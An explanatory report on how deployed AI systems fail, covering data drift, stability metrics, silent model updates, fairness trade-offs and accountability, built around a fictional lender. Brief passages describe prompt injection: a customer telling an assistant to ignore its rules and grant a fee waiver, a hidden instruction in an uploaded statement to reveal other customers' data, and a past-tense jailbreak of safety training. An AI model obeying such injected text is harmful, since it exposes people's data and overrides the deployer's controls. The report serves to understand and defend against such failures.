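# How deployed AI systems fail: data drift, prompt exploitation, personal data misuse, unequal outcomes, unexplained decisions and unclear responsibility

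## What a production failure is and who is involved

Organisations use AI systems to score loan applications, sort job candidates, flag suspected fraud and answer customers. Before a system goes live, somebody normally tests it on past cases with known outcomes, or on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions with agreed answers. Production is the period after that, when an organisation uses the system on real cases with real consequences. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a study for the US standards agency NIST, counts a system as deployed once it is in "at least partial working operation". By that definition, a pilot with two hundred real customers is already production.

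A production failure is a wrong, harmful or unaccountable result that a system brings about in that period, whether or not it passed its tests. Two organisations usually stand behind it. The provider builds a model or AI product and supplies it to others, and the deployer uses the system in its own work or offers it to its customers. Six failures recur:

1. Data drift is a change, after training, in the data a model receives or in the relation between those data and the outcome it predicts. When the same inputs come to imply a different outcome, the name for it is concept drift.
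2. Prompt exploitation is any use of text or other input to make a language-model system do what its deployer did not intend. In prompt injection, the system takes input as an instruction. The injection is direct if the user types it and indirect if it sits in material the system reads, such as a web page or an email.
3. Misuse of personal data happens when someone collects, keeps, reveals or reuses information about people in ways that they did not agree to or that the law forbids.
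4. A group disparity is a difference between groups of people in a system's errors or outcomes.
5. An adverse decision denies or worsens something for a person, such as a loan, a job, a benefit or a treatment. It becomes a failure of its own when nobody can tell that person the reason.
6. An accountability gap exists when harm has occurred and no person or organisation clearly has the duty, the power and the information to answer for it.

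These categories overlap because they describe different stages of a failure. Drift is a cause, a group disparity is a pattern in results that is visible only across many people, and an accountability gap arises after the harm. A bank could experience all three in one year, so any count of failures by type depends a good deal on who classifies them.

### What a test holds fixed

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the research by more than 100 experts, uses the term "evaluation gap" for the difference between test results and performance in use. Much of this gap arises because tests hold conditions fixed.

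A tester chooses a fixed set of cases, but production data keep changing. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) lists common problems: data quality deteriorates, upstream sources fail, and relationships that the model learned stop holding. The mix of people can also differ from the test set. If the test included few novice users or few members of a minority, its average score can look good even when the system performs badly for them, a problem that *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) calls distributional concealment.

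User behavior is harder to hold constant than data. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 people in the UK written medical scenarios and asked them what might be wrong and what to do about it. Some used a language model, and others relied on whatever they would use at home. When the researchers gave the full scenarios directly to the models, the answers included a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models identified one in fewer than 34.5% of cases, and the group without an assigned model had 1.76 times their odds of doing so.

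The transcripts show that information was lost at two points. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the participant's opening message described only part of the problem. A relevant condition came up in roughly two thirds to three quarters of the conversations, depending on the model, but many participants did not include it in their final answer. Neither exam questions on the same conditions nor simulated patients predicted these results well. The models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) are now several generations old, and a newer one may ask better follow-up questions, so the gap between test scores and users' results may well have changed. The experiment still shows that a model can score almost perfectly on complete, well-worded cases while ordinary people who use it get poor results.

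Some users also have hostile aims. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites researchers who got past a model's safety training by rephrasing harmful requests, for instance in the past tense. An attacker needs only one such trick that testers didn't anticipate.

Test scores usually come from a bare model that receives a question and returns an answer, but deployers wrap the model in code that splits up tasks, calls other programs or combines several answers. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, ran six models on four safety benchmarks, first bare and then inside three such wrappers, producing about 60,000 scored answers. Two wrappers made almost no difference on average. The third, which splits a task among separate copies of the model and merges their results, lowered measured safety by 7.3 percentage points.

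When the wrapper split up the questions, it often dropped the multiple-choice options, and the format of a question alone can shift these scores by 5 to 20 points. Part of the fall may therefore reflect a change in what the test measured rather than a more dangerous model, so the result does not prove that wrappers make models unsafe. It does show that a score from one set-up should not be assumed to hold in another. On a benchmark for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), the wrapper that splits tasks made Claude Opus 4.6 score 16.8 points worse and Llama 4 score 18.8 points better. Gringras concludes that each configuration needs its own test.

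Most tests involve no staff, but in production, clerks, nurses or loan officers receive the output and act on it. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, warn that people responsible for the final decision may approve the machine's suggestion without properly checking it. This reflects automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's recommendation even when one's own judgement or other evidence points elsewhere. Problems can also arise in the surrounding organisation. *Beyond Model Readiness* (2026) describes two public-sector projects in which promising technology ran into trouble over approvals, access to data, staffing and fit with existing work. Examining the model would not have revealed these problems, though two projects cannot show how common they are.

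Finally, a test result applies only to the version of the model that was tested. A provider that hosts a model can make a silent update, changing the model without telling those who build on it, and the model in use is then no longer the one that was tested. Announced changes also create work: participants in the NIST workshops behind Rao and colleagues' study said it was difficult to keep up with vendors' rapid releases and check each new feature against their own policies before using it.

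### Model, system and management

When people say that "the AI" got something wrong, they tend to conflate the model, the system and its management. A model is a mathematical function whose settings a computer has learned from data. A system is everything that makes the model useful: the data sources that feed it, the code that runs it, and the application that displays or acts on its output. Management is how the organisation oversees the model and the system, including who checks the results, what level of error triggers action, and who may switch the system off. Naveed and colleagues count people and processes as part of the system, but treating management separately is useful because a better model does not make up for a missing check.

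In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) borrow a method from aviation and other safety-critical fields, where investigators treat an accident as the end of a chain of causes. In one of their examples, a prompt injection leads an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks by itself with software tools) to send a user's private information to a stranger. The malicious text on a web page and poor filtering of input are both causes, and excessive access to tools and data can make the damage worse. Different people can act on each of these. Asking whether the fault lay "in the model or in the organisation" therefore often means asking which repair would have been cheapest and most likely to work, and the answer may involve more than one place.

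An AI system's answers can get worse without any of the crashes, delays or error messages that ordinary software monitoring checks for. Naveed and colleagues call these silent failures. To catch them, someone has to compare the system's outputs with what later happened, and there is little evidence on how well current methods do this. Of the 78 sources in their review that presented a monitoring approach or tool, 45 included no formal evaluation and only nine evaluated it in live production. Organisations can also adopt an AI management system, which is the set of policies, roles, checks and corrections they use to govern their AI. ISO/IEC 42001 is the international standard for these systems.

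### The chain of actors

The chain begins with the model provider, which trains the model. A product vendor turns that model into something a customer can use, such as a chat assistant or a document checker, and is therefore the provider of the finished product. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) points out that such firms depend on others behind the scenes yet heavily influence how the public meets and understands the model. They can also become tied to one model, because an application that relies on its quirks is expensive to move to another. The deployer comes next, including the staff who operate the system or review its output, and the person affected comes last.

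The person harmed by a failure may never deal with the system directly. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of independent Turkish media outlets that had no part in running Google's search engine but lost 60 to 80% of their traffic after Google changed its search algorithms.

Names for the middle links vary between sources. Reed and colleagues use "deployer" for the firm that adapts a model for a particular use and "user" for the bank or insurer that works with the result. Under the EU's AI Act, the bank or insurer is the deployer, and this report uses the term in that sense.

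According to Reed and colleagues, a model's developer knows its weaknesses but not how people will use it, while the business that deploys it knows the use but may not know the weaknesses. This is partly because of commercial secrecy. Sometimes a firm also doesn't realise that it has created a risk, or the risk arises only when two firms' components are combined. They conclude that putting all the responsibility on one party makes it liable for things it doesn't know about or control. They would keep the deployer mainly responsible and give its suppliers duties as well. The argument for holding a single party responsible is that the person affected usually deals with the deployer and can't find out who supplied what.

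The fourth survey of AI in British finance by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, published in the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), gives some idea of how far deployers depend on others. Outside suppliers provide 53% of the AI systems that matter most to the firms, according to Wraight's *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (2026). Only 24% of firms said they understood these third-party systems in depth, and 81% relied mainly on the suppliers' own assurances, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *英国央行调查：80%金融机构已用AI智能体，仅2%赋予高自主权* (2026). About 100 firms completed the survey. They assessed themselves and have little reason to understate their own understanding, so the share that understand these systems in depth could be below 24%.

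### A fictional lender

Larkfield, a fictional consumer lender, runs two AI systems. The first is a credit-scoring model that Larkfield trained on ten years of its own loans to estimate how likely an applicant is to miss repayments. Larkfield refuses applicants above a certain risk, and a loan officer reviews the borderline cases. The second is the customer assistant on its website. A software vendor built it around a language model hosted by a large provider, and gave it access to account records and help pages.

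*Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) describes the same contrast in general terms: AI for a single task typically has a tightly integrated chain from data to model, while general-purpose AI spreads the work over many specialised firms. Larkfield can open every file behind its credit model, but for the assistant it has only a contract and a support line. Under the AI Act, Larkfield would count as the credit model's provider as well as its deployer, because the definition quoted by the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, covers anyone who develops a system and puts it into service under their own name.

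If interest rates rise, a mix of income and debt that used to indicate a safe borrower could come to indicate a risky one, a change known as concept drift. Retesting the model on old loans would not reveal the problem, and Larkfield would learn of it late because borrowers take months to default. An unannounced update could also change the assistant overnight, even if customers kept asking the same questions.

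Prompt exploitation could happen in the chat window, when a customer tells the assistant to ignore its rules and confirm a fee waiver. It could also happen through an uploaded bank statement that contains a hidden instruction to reveal other customers' details. The damage depends partly on the model and partly on whether the vendor gave the assistant access to records it didn't need.

Customers mention divorces and illnesses to the assistant. If the vendor keeps those conversations for another product without permission, or Larkfield adds them to its credit scoring without telling customers, that is personal data misuse, even though both models are working as designed.

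The credit model may also treat groups differently. Few of the old loans went to people with short credit histories, so among applicants who would have repaid, the model refuses recent immigrants more often than others. When one of them asks why, the loan officer who signed the refusal letter cannot name the reason, and the letter gives only a score. The refusal is therefore an unexplained adverse decision.

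Then the assistant tells a borrower that skipping one payment will do no harm, and the missed payment appears on the borrower's credit file. Larkfield blames the vendor, the vendor blames the model, and the model's provider points to terms of use that forbid financial advice. Unless a court or regulator decides who is responsible, the borrower faces an accountability gap.

### Kinds of evidence

Nobody has a complete record of how often real organisations end up in Larkfield's position. There are seven kinds of evidence, each with a typical weakness.

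Theory can show what follows from a set of assumptions, but not how often those assumptions hold in a real workplace. Controlled experiments can isolate a cause, but they usually rely on artificial tasks. For example, the participants in the study by Bean and colleagues were not ill. Measurements of systems in use are more realistic, but *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026), which takes its examples from automated driving, shows that they can easily mislead when nobody has defined how many opportunities for failure there were.

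Court and regulator records can contain documents that outsiders would not otherwise see, but only for disputes that someone had the means and persistence to pursue. A case report can trace a single failure from start to finish but cannot show whether it was typical.

Incident collections contain thousands of cases, mostly reported by outsiders. Allmendinger and colleagues found that fewer than 2% of the incidents they studied had been reported by the organisations involved, and Ezell and colleagues note that public databases usually lack the internal records needed to establish a cause. Surveys collect internal accounts from organisations that would never appear in a news story or a lawsuit, but those accounts include only what the organisations are willing to say about themselves.

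## Data drift in theory: why a tested model becomes wrong

A credit model learns from old loans and then scores people who apply later. Its estimates stay right only while the later applicants resemble the earlier ones in certain ways, and probability theory shows which ones.

### Three ways for data to drift

Let X stand for what a lender knows about an applicant, such as income, debts and credit history. Let Y stand for what happens to the loan, default or repayment. The joint distribution P(X, Y) gives the frequency of every combination of applicant and outcome, and there are two ways to split it into factors:

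P(X, Y) = P(X) · P(Y | X) = P(Y) · P(X | Y)

P(X) describes the mix of applicants. A credit model estimates P(Y | X), the chance that an applicant with given characteristics will default. P(Y) is the overall default rate, and P(X | Y) describes the characteristics of defaulters and repayers. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), a study of models that track what students have learned, defines three kinds of drift by the factor that changes.

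Covariate shift, or a change in inputs, occurs when P(X) changes while P(Y | X) stays the same. For example, if Larkfield, the fictional lender, started advertising to students, its applicants would become younger and poorer, but a person with a given income, debt and history would be as risky as before.

Label shift is a change in outcome rates, P(Y), while P(X | Y) stays the same. For example, more people default, but defaulters have the same characteristics as before. By Bayes' rule, an applicant's odds of default equal the overall odds multiplied by a factor that depends only on P(X | Y). If the overall default rate rises from 5% to 10%, the overall odds rise from 5/95 to 10/90, so everyone's odds grow by a factor of 2.1. A 2% risk becomes about 4%, and a 20% risk becomes about 35%. The model still ranks applicants correctly, but its probabilities are all too low until everyone's odds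 are multiplied by 2.1. Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2025) note in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* that this kind of drift rarely occurs alone.

Concept drift is a change in P(Y | X), the probability of an outcome Y given the inputs X. For example, higher interest rates can turn safe borrowers into risky ones. In pure concept drift, the distribution of the inputs, P(X), stays the same.

### Why changed inputs can be harmless

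A model's overall error rate is a weighted average. Each type of applicant x contributes the model's error rate on that type, r(x), weighted by how common the type is:

error = Σ P(x) · r(x)

When the mix of inputs changes, only the weights change. Suppose Larkfield's model decides correctly for 95% of salaried applicants and 80% of self-employed ones. With nine salaried applicants for every self-employed one, its overall accuracy is 93.5%. If half the applicants are self-employed, accuracy falls to 87.5%, and if none are, it rises to 95%. If the model were equally accurate on both groups, changing their proportions would not affect its overall accuracy. Concept drift changes r(x), and can do so for every type of applicant at once, even if the weights stay the same.

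Theorists use this set-up to prove limits on a model's error after a shift. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026), for example, seeks to bound that error by the model's earlier error plus a measure of how far the distributions have moved. Such a bound caps the harm a shift could do, but a lender can't use it to determine whether a particular shift has made its model worse.

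A change in the mix of applicants can still do a lot of harm by itself. *A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration* (Wang, 2026) shows this with simulated loans. Credit analysts often judge a model by its KS (Kolmogorov–Smirnov) statistic, the largest gap between the cumulative score distributions of good and bad payers. It ranges from zero, when the scores don't separate the two groups at all, to 100%, when they separate them perfectly. Wang raised the share of a high-risk group from 35% to 75%, and KS fell from 51.3% to 21.5% even though the model hadn't changed. Reweighting the old loans to match the new mix gave a KS of 20.7%, so the change in mix explained nearly all of the fall.

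In another simulation, Wang kept the inputs the same and weakened the link between scores and outcomes. KS fell from 74.6% to 27.3%, and reweighting made almost no difference. A lender who saw only the drop in KS could not tell this situation from the previous one, and the two need different repairs. Real data would probably be messier. Wang trained a classifier to tell old applicants from new ones, and it scored 0.644 even where the two groups had identical distributions by construction. Guessing would score 0.5.

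The amount of change in a model's inputs is a poor guide to how much accuracy it will lose. Luu, Khashabi and colleagues (2021), in *Time Waits for No One! Analysis and Challenges of Temporal Misalignment*, trained GPT-2, an early language model, on data from one period and tested it on data from another. In two tasks that used tweets, the model lost about 7.7 points of F1 (a standard accuracy score out of 100) for each year between training and test data when guessing a politician's party, but only about one point when identifying whether a name belonged to a person, an organisation or a place. Knowing that language on Twitter had changed would not have revealed which task would suffer the larger loss. The outcome rates in the party task had also changed. Republican tweets outnumbered Democratic ones by more than two to one in 2015, and by 2020 the ratio had reversed.

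### The population stability index

Lenders can't wait for defaults before they check a model, so they compare today's applicants with the ones on whom they built it. According to du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023), in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*, the most widely used measure is the population stability index. The lender sorts scores into bands and compares each band's expected share, e, with its actual share, a:

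PSI = Σ (a − e) · ln(a / e)

Both factors always have the same sign, so every band that has grown or shrunk adds to the total. Here are Larkfield's figures:

| Score band | Expected share (e) | Actual share (a) | (a − e) · ln(a / e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | 20% | 30% | 0.0405 |
| Medium risk | 30% | 35% | 0.0077 |
| Low risk | 50% | 35% | 0.0535 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.102 |

By a common rule of thumb, a value below 0.1 means no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 means a small change, and anything higher means a substantial change. Larkfield's value is just above 0.1.

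If 15% of loans in the high-risk band default, 5% in the medium band and 1% in the low band, 1,000 loans with the expected shares would produce 30 + 15 + 5 = 50 defaults. With the actual shares, they would produce 66. The model would forecast those 66 correctly, because the risk within each band is the same as before.

In the next case, the shares return to 20, 30 and 50%, but defaults in the medium band rise from 5% to 12%. Every a now equals its e, so every logarithm is ln 1 = 0 and the index is zero, even though 71 loans default and the model still forecasts 50. In the previous case, the index rose although the model was right. If medium-risk loans make money only when fewer than 8% of them default, Larkfield is now losing money on 30% of its lending.

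If the distribution of X has not changed, no statistic computed from X alone can reveal concept drift, because the scores and anything else a lender could calculate from X will have the same distribution as before. Methods that detect concept drift without outcomes therefore rely on an assumption, stated in *Time to Retrain?* (2024), that the inputs and their relation to the outcome usually change together. This is often reasonable, since a recession, for example, changes people's incomes as well as their ability to repay. But du Pisanie and colleagues warn that a debt-collection model can look stable while inflation or higher interest rates are already putting borrowers under financial pressure.

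The thresholds can mislead because the index ignores sample size, and a small sample produces high values by chance. With ten bands and 60 customers, an index of around 0.15 is typical even if nothing has changed. If a band is empty in one period and occupied in the other, the index becomes infinite. The index also can't distinguish a change in people from a change in measurement. In an example from du Pisanie and colleagues, a new credit provider checks everybody's file for marketing, so every customer gains one more credit enquiry and appears riskier without being so.

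### Late outcomes and false alarms

Comparing forecasts with actual defaults would reveal concept drift directly, but it takes time because lenders often define default as three missed payments within 12 months. If Larkfield makes 1,000 loans a month and the medium band deteriorates as above, each month's loans will include 21 extra defaults. By the time the first month's loans are a year old, Larkfield will have made loans that lead to about 250 extra defaults. Early missed payments would give some warning, though a borrower who misses one payment may well catch up.

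Small samples add to the delay. A lender that expects five defaults among 100 customers will see eight or more about one time in eight by chance. In other fields, the true outcome may never be known. Rao and colleagues cite research saying that correct answers for deployed systems are often late, expensive or unavailable. Participants in their workshops also asked whether anyone had set a performance baseline.

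Organisations therefore monitor the inputs instead, often dozens at once, which produces false alarms. A test at the 5% level raises an alarm 5% of the time when nothing has changed. With 50 features, that means an average of 2.5 false alarms per round of testing, or 30 a year if the rounds are monthly. If the tests are independent, only about 8% of rounds will have no false alarms. Testing each feature at the 0.1% level reduces false alarms to an average of one every 20 rounds, but genuine changes then have to be larger to raise an alarm.

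Large samples create the opposite problem, because tests then flag real changes that are too small to matter in practice. Du Pisanie and colleagues describe a customer base that was 50% male when the lender built its model and is 50.5% male now, with 100,000 customers in each sample. A standard test rejects stability (p = 0.15%), although hardly any lender would care about the change. The stability index for the same change is 0.0001.

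*Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025), by Tan, Shih and colleagues at American Express, describes controlling false alarms as extremely challenging when datasets are huge and outcomes arrive late. Their detector catches more real drift than earlier methods for the same computing budget. Without outcomes, however, it is still subject to the limit above and can't detect concept drift that leaves no trace in the inputs.

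Even a correct drift alarm doesn't identify the cause. Leest, Raibulet and colleagues (2025), in *From Tea Leaves to System Maps*, imagine a website where visits by younger users suddenly drop. A marketing campaign aimed at older shoppers may have temporarily skewed the traffic, in which case the right response is to wait. A competitor's sale may have changed how younger users behave, which calls for retraining the model. Or somebody may have changed a data format and corrupted the records, in which case an engineer has to repair the pipeline. Staff who receive many alarms they can't interpret tend to stop paying attention to them.

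### Refused applicants and feedback

Some outcomes are never observed because the model's decisions prevent them. When Larkfield refuses an applicant, it never learns whether that person would have repaid. Its records therefore show which loans defaulted but not which refusals were wrong. If a group's default rate falls from 15% to 4% while Larkfield refuses everyone in it, Larkfield's data will never show the improvement. Moving the approval cutoff is also a problem, because it changes who is in the data. Wang notes that a new cutoff can shift the KS statistic even when the model ranks people as well as before.

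Feedback arises when a lender retrains a model on data that the lender's own decisions have shaped. Suppose that 30% of applicants with short credit histories can show a loan officer a letter from a long-standing employer. The model doesn't use these letters. Applicants with a letter default at a rate of 4% and the others at 16%, for an average of 12.4%. The officers accept only those with a letter. A year later, Larkfield retrains its model on accepted loans, and the new model predicts a 4% default rate for applicants with short credit histories. If Larkfield then drops the officers' review to save money and accepts the whole group, about three times as many loans will default as the model predicts.

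Decisions based on a model's predictions can also change the outcomes. A lender that charges risky customers more interest makes their payments harder to meet, so some will default because of the higher rate, and the data will seem to confirm the original score. If Larkfield instead phones borrowers whom the model flags and offers them a payment plan, fewer of them default and the model seems to have overestimated their risk. Hospital models that predict sepsis have the same problem, because early treatment can prevent it.

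One remedy for missing outcomes is to approve a small random sample of the applicants whom the model would refuse and record whether they repay. This gives the lender unbiased evidence about such applicants, but it loses money when some of them default, and those borrowers are harmed too.

### When the model changes and the inputs do not

So far the model has stayed fixed. When a provider updates the language model behind Larkfield's assistant, the error rate changes even though the questions and the right answers, and therefore P(X) and P(Y | X), stay the same. Strictly speaking, this isn't data drift, and no test on the inputs can detect it. Researchers study unannounced updates by comparing a hosted model's answers to the same questions over time.

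Versions of the same model can behave very differently. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) compared how successive versions of commercial models rated the same research papers for acceptance. When the prompt stated that about 30% of papers get in, Claude Opus 4.6 accepted 92% of them and Opus 5.5 accepted 12%. Changing the prompt or the software around the model moved a given version's acceptance share by at most 25 percentage points, while the gap between versions stayed between 43 and 79 points. The Opus comparison covered only about two dozen papers, but 19 of them went from accept to reject and none went the other way. A deployer who has tuned a prompt for one version can't assume that it will work on the next.

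Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, propose a simple measure of such changes. The deployer saves a set of requests, runs both versions on it, and notes what each does with every request, for example answer it, decline it, pass it to a person or authorise an action. The measure is the share of requests on which the two versions differ:

D = Pr[ old action ≠ new action ]

Suppose Larkfield saves 1,000 customer requests. The old and new versions each answer 900 and pass 100 to staff. But the new version answers 40 fee disputes that the old one passed to staff, and passes on 40 harmless questions that the old one answered. D is therefore 8% even though the totals are the same, and Larkfield has a list of 80 requests to inspect.

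D does not distinguish good changes from bad ones, and it gives a mistaken refund the same weight as a misrouted greeting. It also misses changes in content. If both versions answer a question, D counts them as the same even when a correct answer has become a wrong one. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), a small manual comparison of Claude models on programming tasks, found such changes. One version wrote JavaScript where the task required Python, and another wrapped its results in unrequested data. Either change could break other software that relies on the output.

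A language model can also respond differently to the same input by chance. A function that passed every test in *Test Before You Deploy* failed one of them the next day. The study interprets the failure as a sign of a silent change in the provider's infrastructure, but without repeated runs on both days, random variation could explain it equally well. Larkfield should therefore also run the old version twice on the same requests and compare the responses. If they differ on 5% of requests, much of the 8% may be noise.

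Scoring the answers for correctness fills part of the gap. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) studies "negative flips", cases that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. The negative flip rate is the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version gets wrong. If the number of correct answers to Larkfield's 1,000 requests rises from 900 to 920, the new version may have fixed 50 errors and introduced 30 new ones, a negative flip rate of 30/900, or 3.3%. In that case, 30 customers who used to get a correct answer no longer do, even though overall accuracy has improved.

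In each of the five main updates that Sheng and Lu tested, the new version failed at least 8% of the short programming problems in HumanEval that the old version had solved. They had switched off random sampling, so chance variation between runs does not explain these failures. The models were small, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and didn't use step-by-step reasoning modes, so the rates may not apply to the largest commercial systems. Sheng and Lu also looked for warning signs that would let a deployer send risky requests back to the old version. Some helped, but none was best across all tasks and updates, and all of them require access to a model's internal probabilities or states, which are often unavailable for hosted models.

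### Remedies and who decides on them

A fall in performance doesn't always mean the model needs repair. Wang proposes that a lender first check whether the fall could be due to chance, then whether its product mix or applicants have changed, and attribute only the remaining fall to the model. In one simulated case, KS dropped by 20.5%, slightly past an alarm threshold of 20%, but the margin of error spanned the threshold. Wang advises monitoring more often in that case and leaving the model unchanged.

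Recalibration is the smallest repair. It keeps the model's ranking and corrects the probabilities attached to its scores, for instance by raising the medium band's estimate from 5% to 12%. This is enough if everyone in the band has become riskier to a similar degree. If the increase is concentrated among people with variable-rate mortgages, for example, the ranking is wrong as well, and recalibration will overstate the risk of the band's safe borrowers. An analyst can do the calculation in an afternoon, but whoever is responsible for lending policy should make the decision, because a 12% estimate exceeds Larkfield's 8% limit and nearly a third of its customers could lose access to credit.

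Retraining fits a new model to recent data and can correct the ranking. But it needs recent outcomes, which arrive late, and the data still lacks outcomes for applicants who were refused in the past. Luu and colleagues found that further training on recent text without correct answers attached helped little compared with training on labelled examples from the right period. Because retraining produces a new model, someone other than its builders should test it before the head of lending approves it.

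Rollback, a return to the previous version, is quick and works well when an update caused the problem. Because speed matters, it makes sense to authorise the engineer on duty in advance. Rollback does not help against concept drift and can make things worse, because the previous model learned from even older data. With a hosted language model, Larkfield can roll back only if the provider still offers the old version, and it would have to secure that by contract before anything goes wrong.

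Withdrawal means that the organisation stops using the system and falls back on manual decisions or a simpler rule. It is the right choice when errors are serious and nobody knows the cause, or when other repairs would take too long. It also reduces revenue and takes up staff time, so managers who depend on the system have a reason to delay it. A senior person who isn't responsible for the system's sales targets should have the power to withdraw it, and the organisation should agree beforehand on what would trigger withdrawal. Many organisations seem not to have done this. A participant in the workshops behind Rao and colleagues' study said it was unclear what the plan was once someone had detected an anomaly. Naveed and colleagues also conclude that monitoring works only if people have clear responsibilities and the organisation can act on what they find.

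US banks have official guidance on these choices. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other regulators in April, advises banks to consider adjusting, recalibrating or redeveloping a model that no longer performs as expected, and to name the people responsible for each stage of its life. It also recommends that banks monitor models they buy from vendors. The guidance replaced a 2011 framework. According to the law firm Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), it also withdrew the examination guidance on credit scoring in place since 1997. The new guidance is not enforceable, and supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. It excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are new and changing quickly. For a US bank with Larkfield's two systems, it would therefore cover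 the credit model but not the assistant.

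## Unequal outcomes and explanations in theory

A lender's model can be accurate overall and still get more decisions wrong for one group of applicants than for another. Whether a difference counts as unfair depends partly on which numbers one compares, and the usual comparisons can lead to conflicting conclusions even when nobody has made a mistake.

### Three measures of equal treatment

Suppose Larkfield refuses every applicant whose estimated risk of default exceeds a cutoff. It could compare two groups in three ways:

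1. Equal selection rates mean that the model refuses the same share of each group. Researchers also call this statistical parity or demographic parity.
2. Equal error rates mean that the model refuses the same share of would-be repayers in each group and accepts the same share of would-be defaulters.
3. Equal meaning of a score, or calibration, means that applicants with the same score default equally often whichever group they belong to. The version for yes-or-no decisions, predictive parity, requires that the same share of refused applicants in each group would have defaulted.

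A dispute over COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend, made the conflict between these measures widely known. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have a high-risk rating. Northpointe, the tool's developer, replied that a high-risk rating predicted reoffending equally well for both groups. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, analysed records of 6,150 defendants and found that both claims were true. In these data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. When the groups reoffend at such different rates, a rating with the same predictive value for both must produce unequal error rates.

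### Why the measures conflict

Chouldechova's argument rests on one equation:

FPR = p/(1 − p) · (1 − PPV)/PPV · (1 − FNR)

For Larkfield, the symbols mean the following:

- p, the base rate, is the share of a group who would default.
- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of would-be repayers whom the model refuses.
- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of would-be defaulters whom the model accepts.
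- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of refused applicants who would have defaulted.

The equation comes from counting refusals among N applicants from one group. Of these applicants, Np would default, and the model refuses Np(1 − FNR) of those defaulters. By the definition of PPV, it also refuses (1 − PPV)/PPV repayers for every defaulter it refuses. Multiplying these two quantities gives the number of refused repayers. Dividing that number by N(1 − p), the total number of repayers, gives the FPR, and N cancels.

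Now let PPV be 0.5 and FNR 0.4 in two groups of 1,000 applicants, with default rates of 10% and 20%:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would default | 100 | 200 |
| Defaulters refused | 60 | 120 |
| Would repay | 900 | 800 |
| Repayers refused | 60 | 120 |
| False positive rate | 6.7% | 15% |
| Share of group refused | 12% | 24% |

In both groups, the model refuses 60% of the applicants who would default, and half of those it refuses would have defaulted. Yet applicants who would repay are more than twice as likely to be refused in group B as in group A.

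Larkfield could give up one equality to get another. If it lowered group B's false positive rate to 6.7% while keeping PPV at 0.5, it could refuse only 53 of the group's 200 defaulters, and the false negative rate would rise from 40% to 73%. Or it could look for a model that ranks group B more accurately and use it to bring both of group B's error rates to group A's levels. Then 69% of the people it refused in group B would have defaulted, compared with 50% in group A, so a refusal would no longer indicate the same risk of default in both groups.

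Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores without a cutoff. They require calibration within each group, the same average score for defaulters in both groups, and the same average score for repayers. Call these averages x and y. In a calibrated model a group's average score equals its base rate, so each group must satisfy

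p = p·x + (1 − p)·y

Two different values of p can both satisfy this only if x = 1 and y = 0, which means the model gives every defaulter a score of 100% and every repayer a score of 0%.

The three conditions can therefore hold together only if prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal. Equal base rates don't guarantee fairness, since a model may still be less accurate for one group. Chouldechova's equation allows one further exception, when a lender never refuses anyone who would have repaid. PPV is then 1 and FPR is zero in both groups, even if the lender approves some people who default. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that their theorem also applies to human decision-makers.

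*The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) cites earlier work showing that any two of the three measures conflict when base rates differ, so switching to equal selection rates doesn't avoid the problem.

The conflict matters more when the difference between groups is larger, so *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) treats departures from fairness as a matter of degree. If Larkfield's groups had default rates of 10% and 11%, equal error rates would require PPVs of about 50% and 53%, a gap few people would object to.

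The base rates may also change. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) notes that the classic proofs treat each group's behaviour as unaffected by the classifier. If refusals push people towards expensive lenders and then into default, those refusals help create the difference in base rates. The equation still holds at any moment, but it doesn't justify accepting the base rates as they are.

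### Who chooses the measure

Kleinberg and colleagues deliberately don't recommend a measure. *The ethics of data mining in healthcare* calls the selection a policy choice, because the trade-offs differ between settings such as critical-care triage and routine screening. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives examples. If a screening test only triggers a second look, equal false negative rates may matter most. In a detention decision, a false positive means holding someone who would not have offended, which favours equal false positive rates. A doctor who applies one threshold to everyone needs a calibrated score.

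In lending, a wrong refusal denies someone credit, and a wrong approval costs the lender money and may leave the borrower with a debt they can't repay. If nobody at Larkfield deliberately weighs these harms, whichever developer sets the cutoff will decide how to balance them, perhaps without noticing. The head of lending should make that decision instead, record the reasons, and answer for the result.

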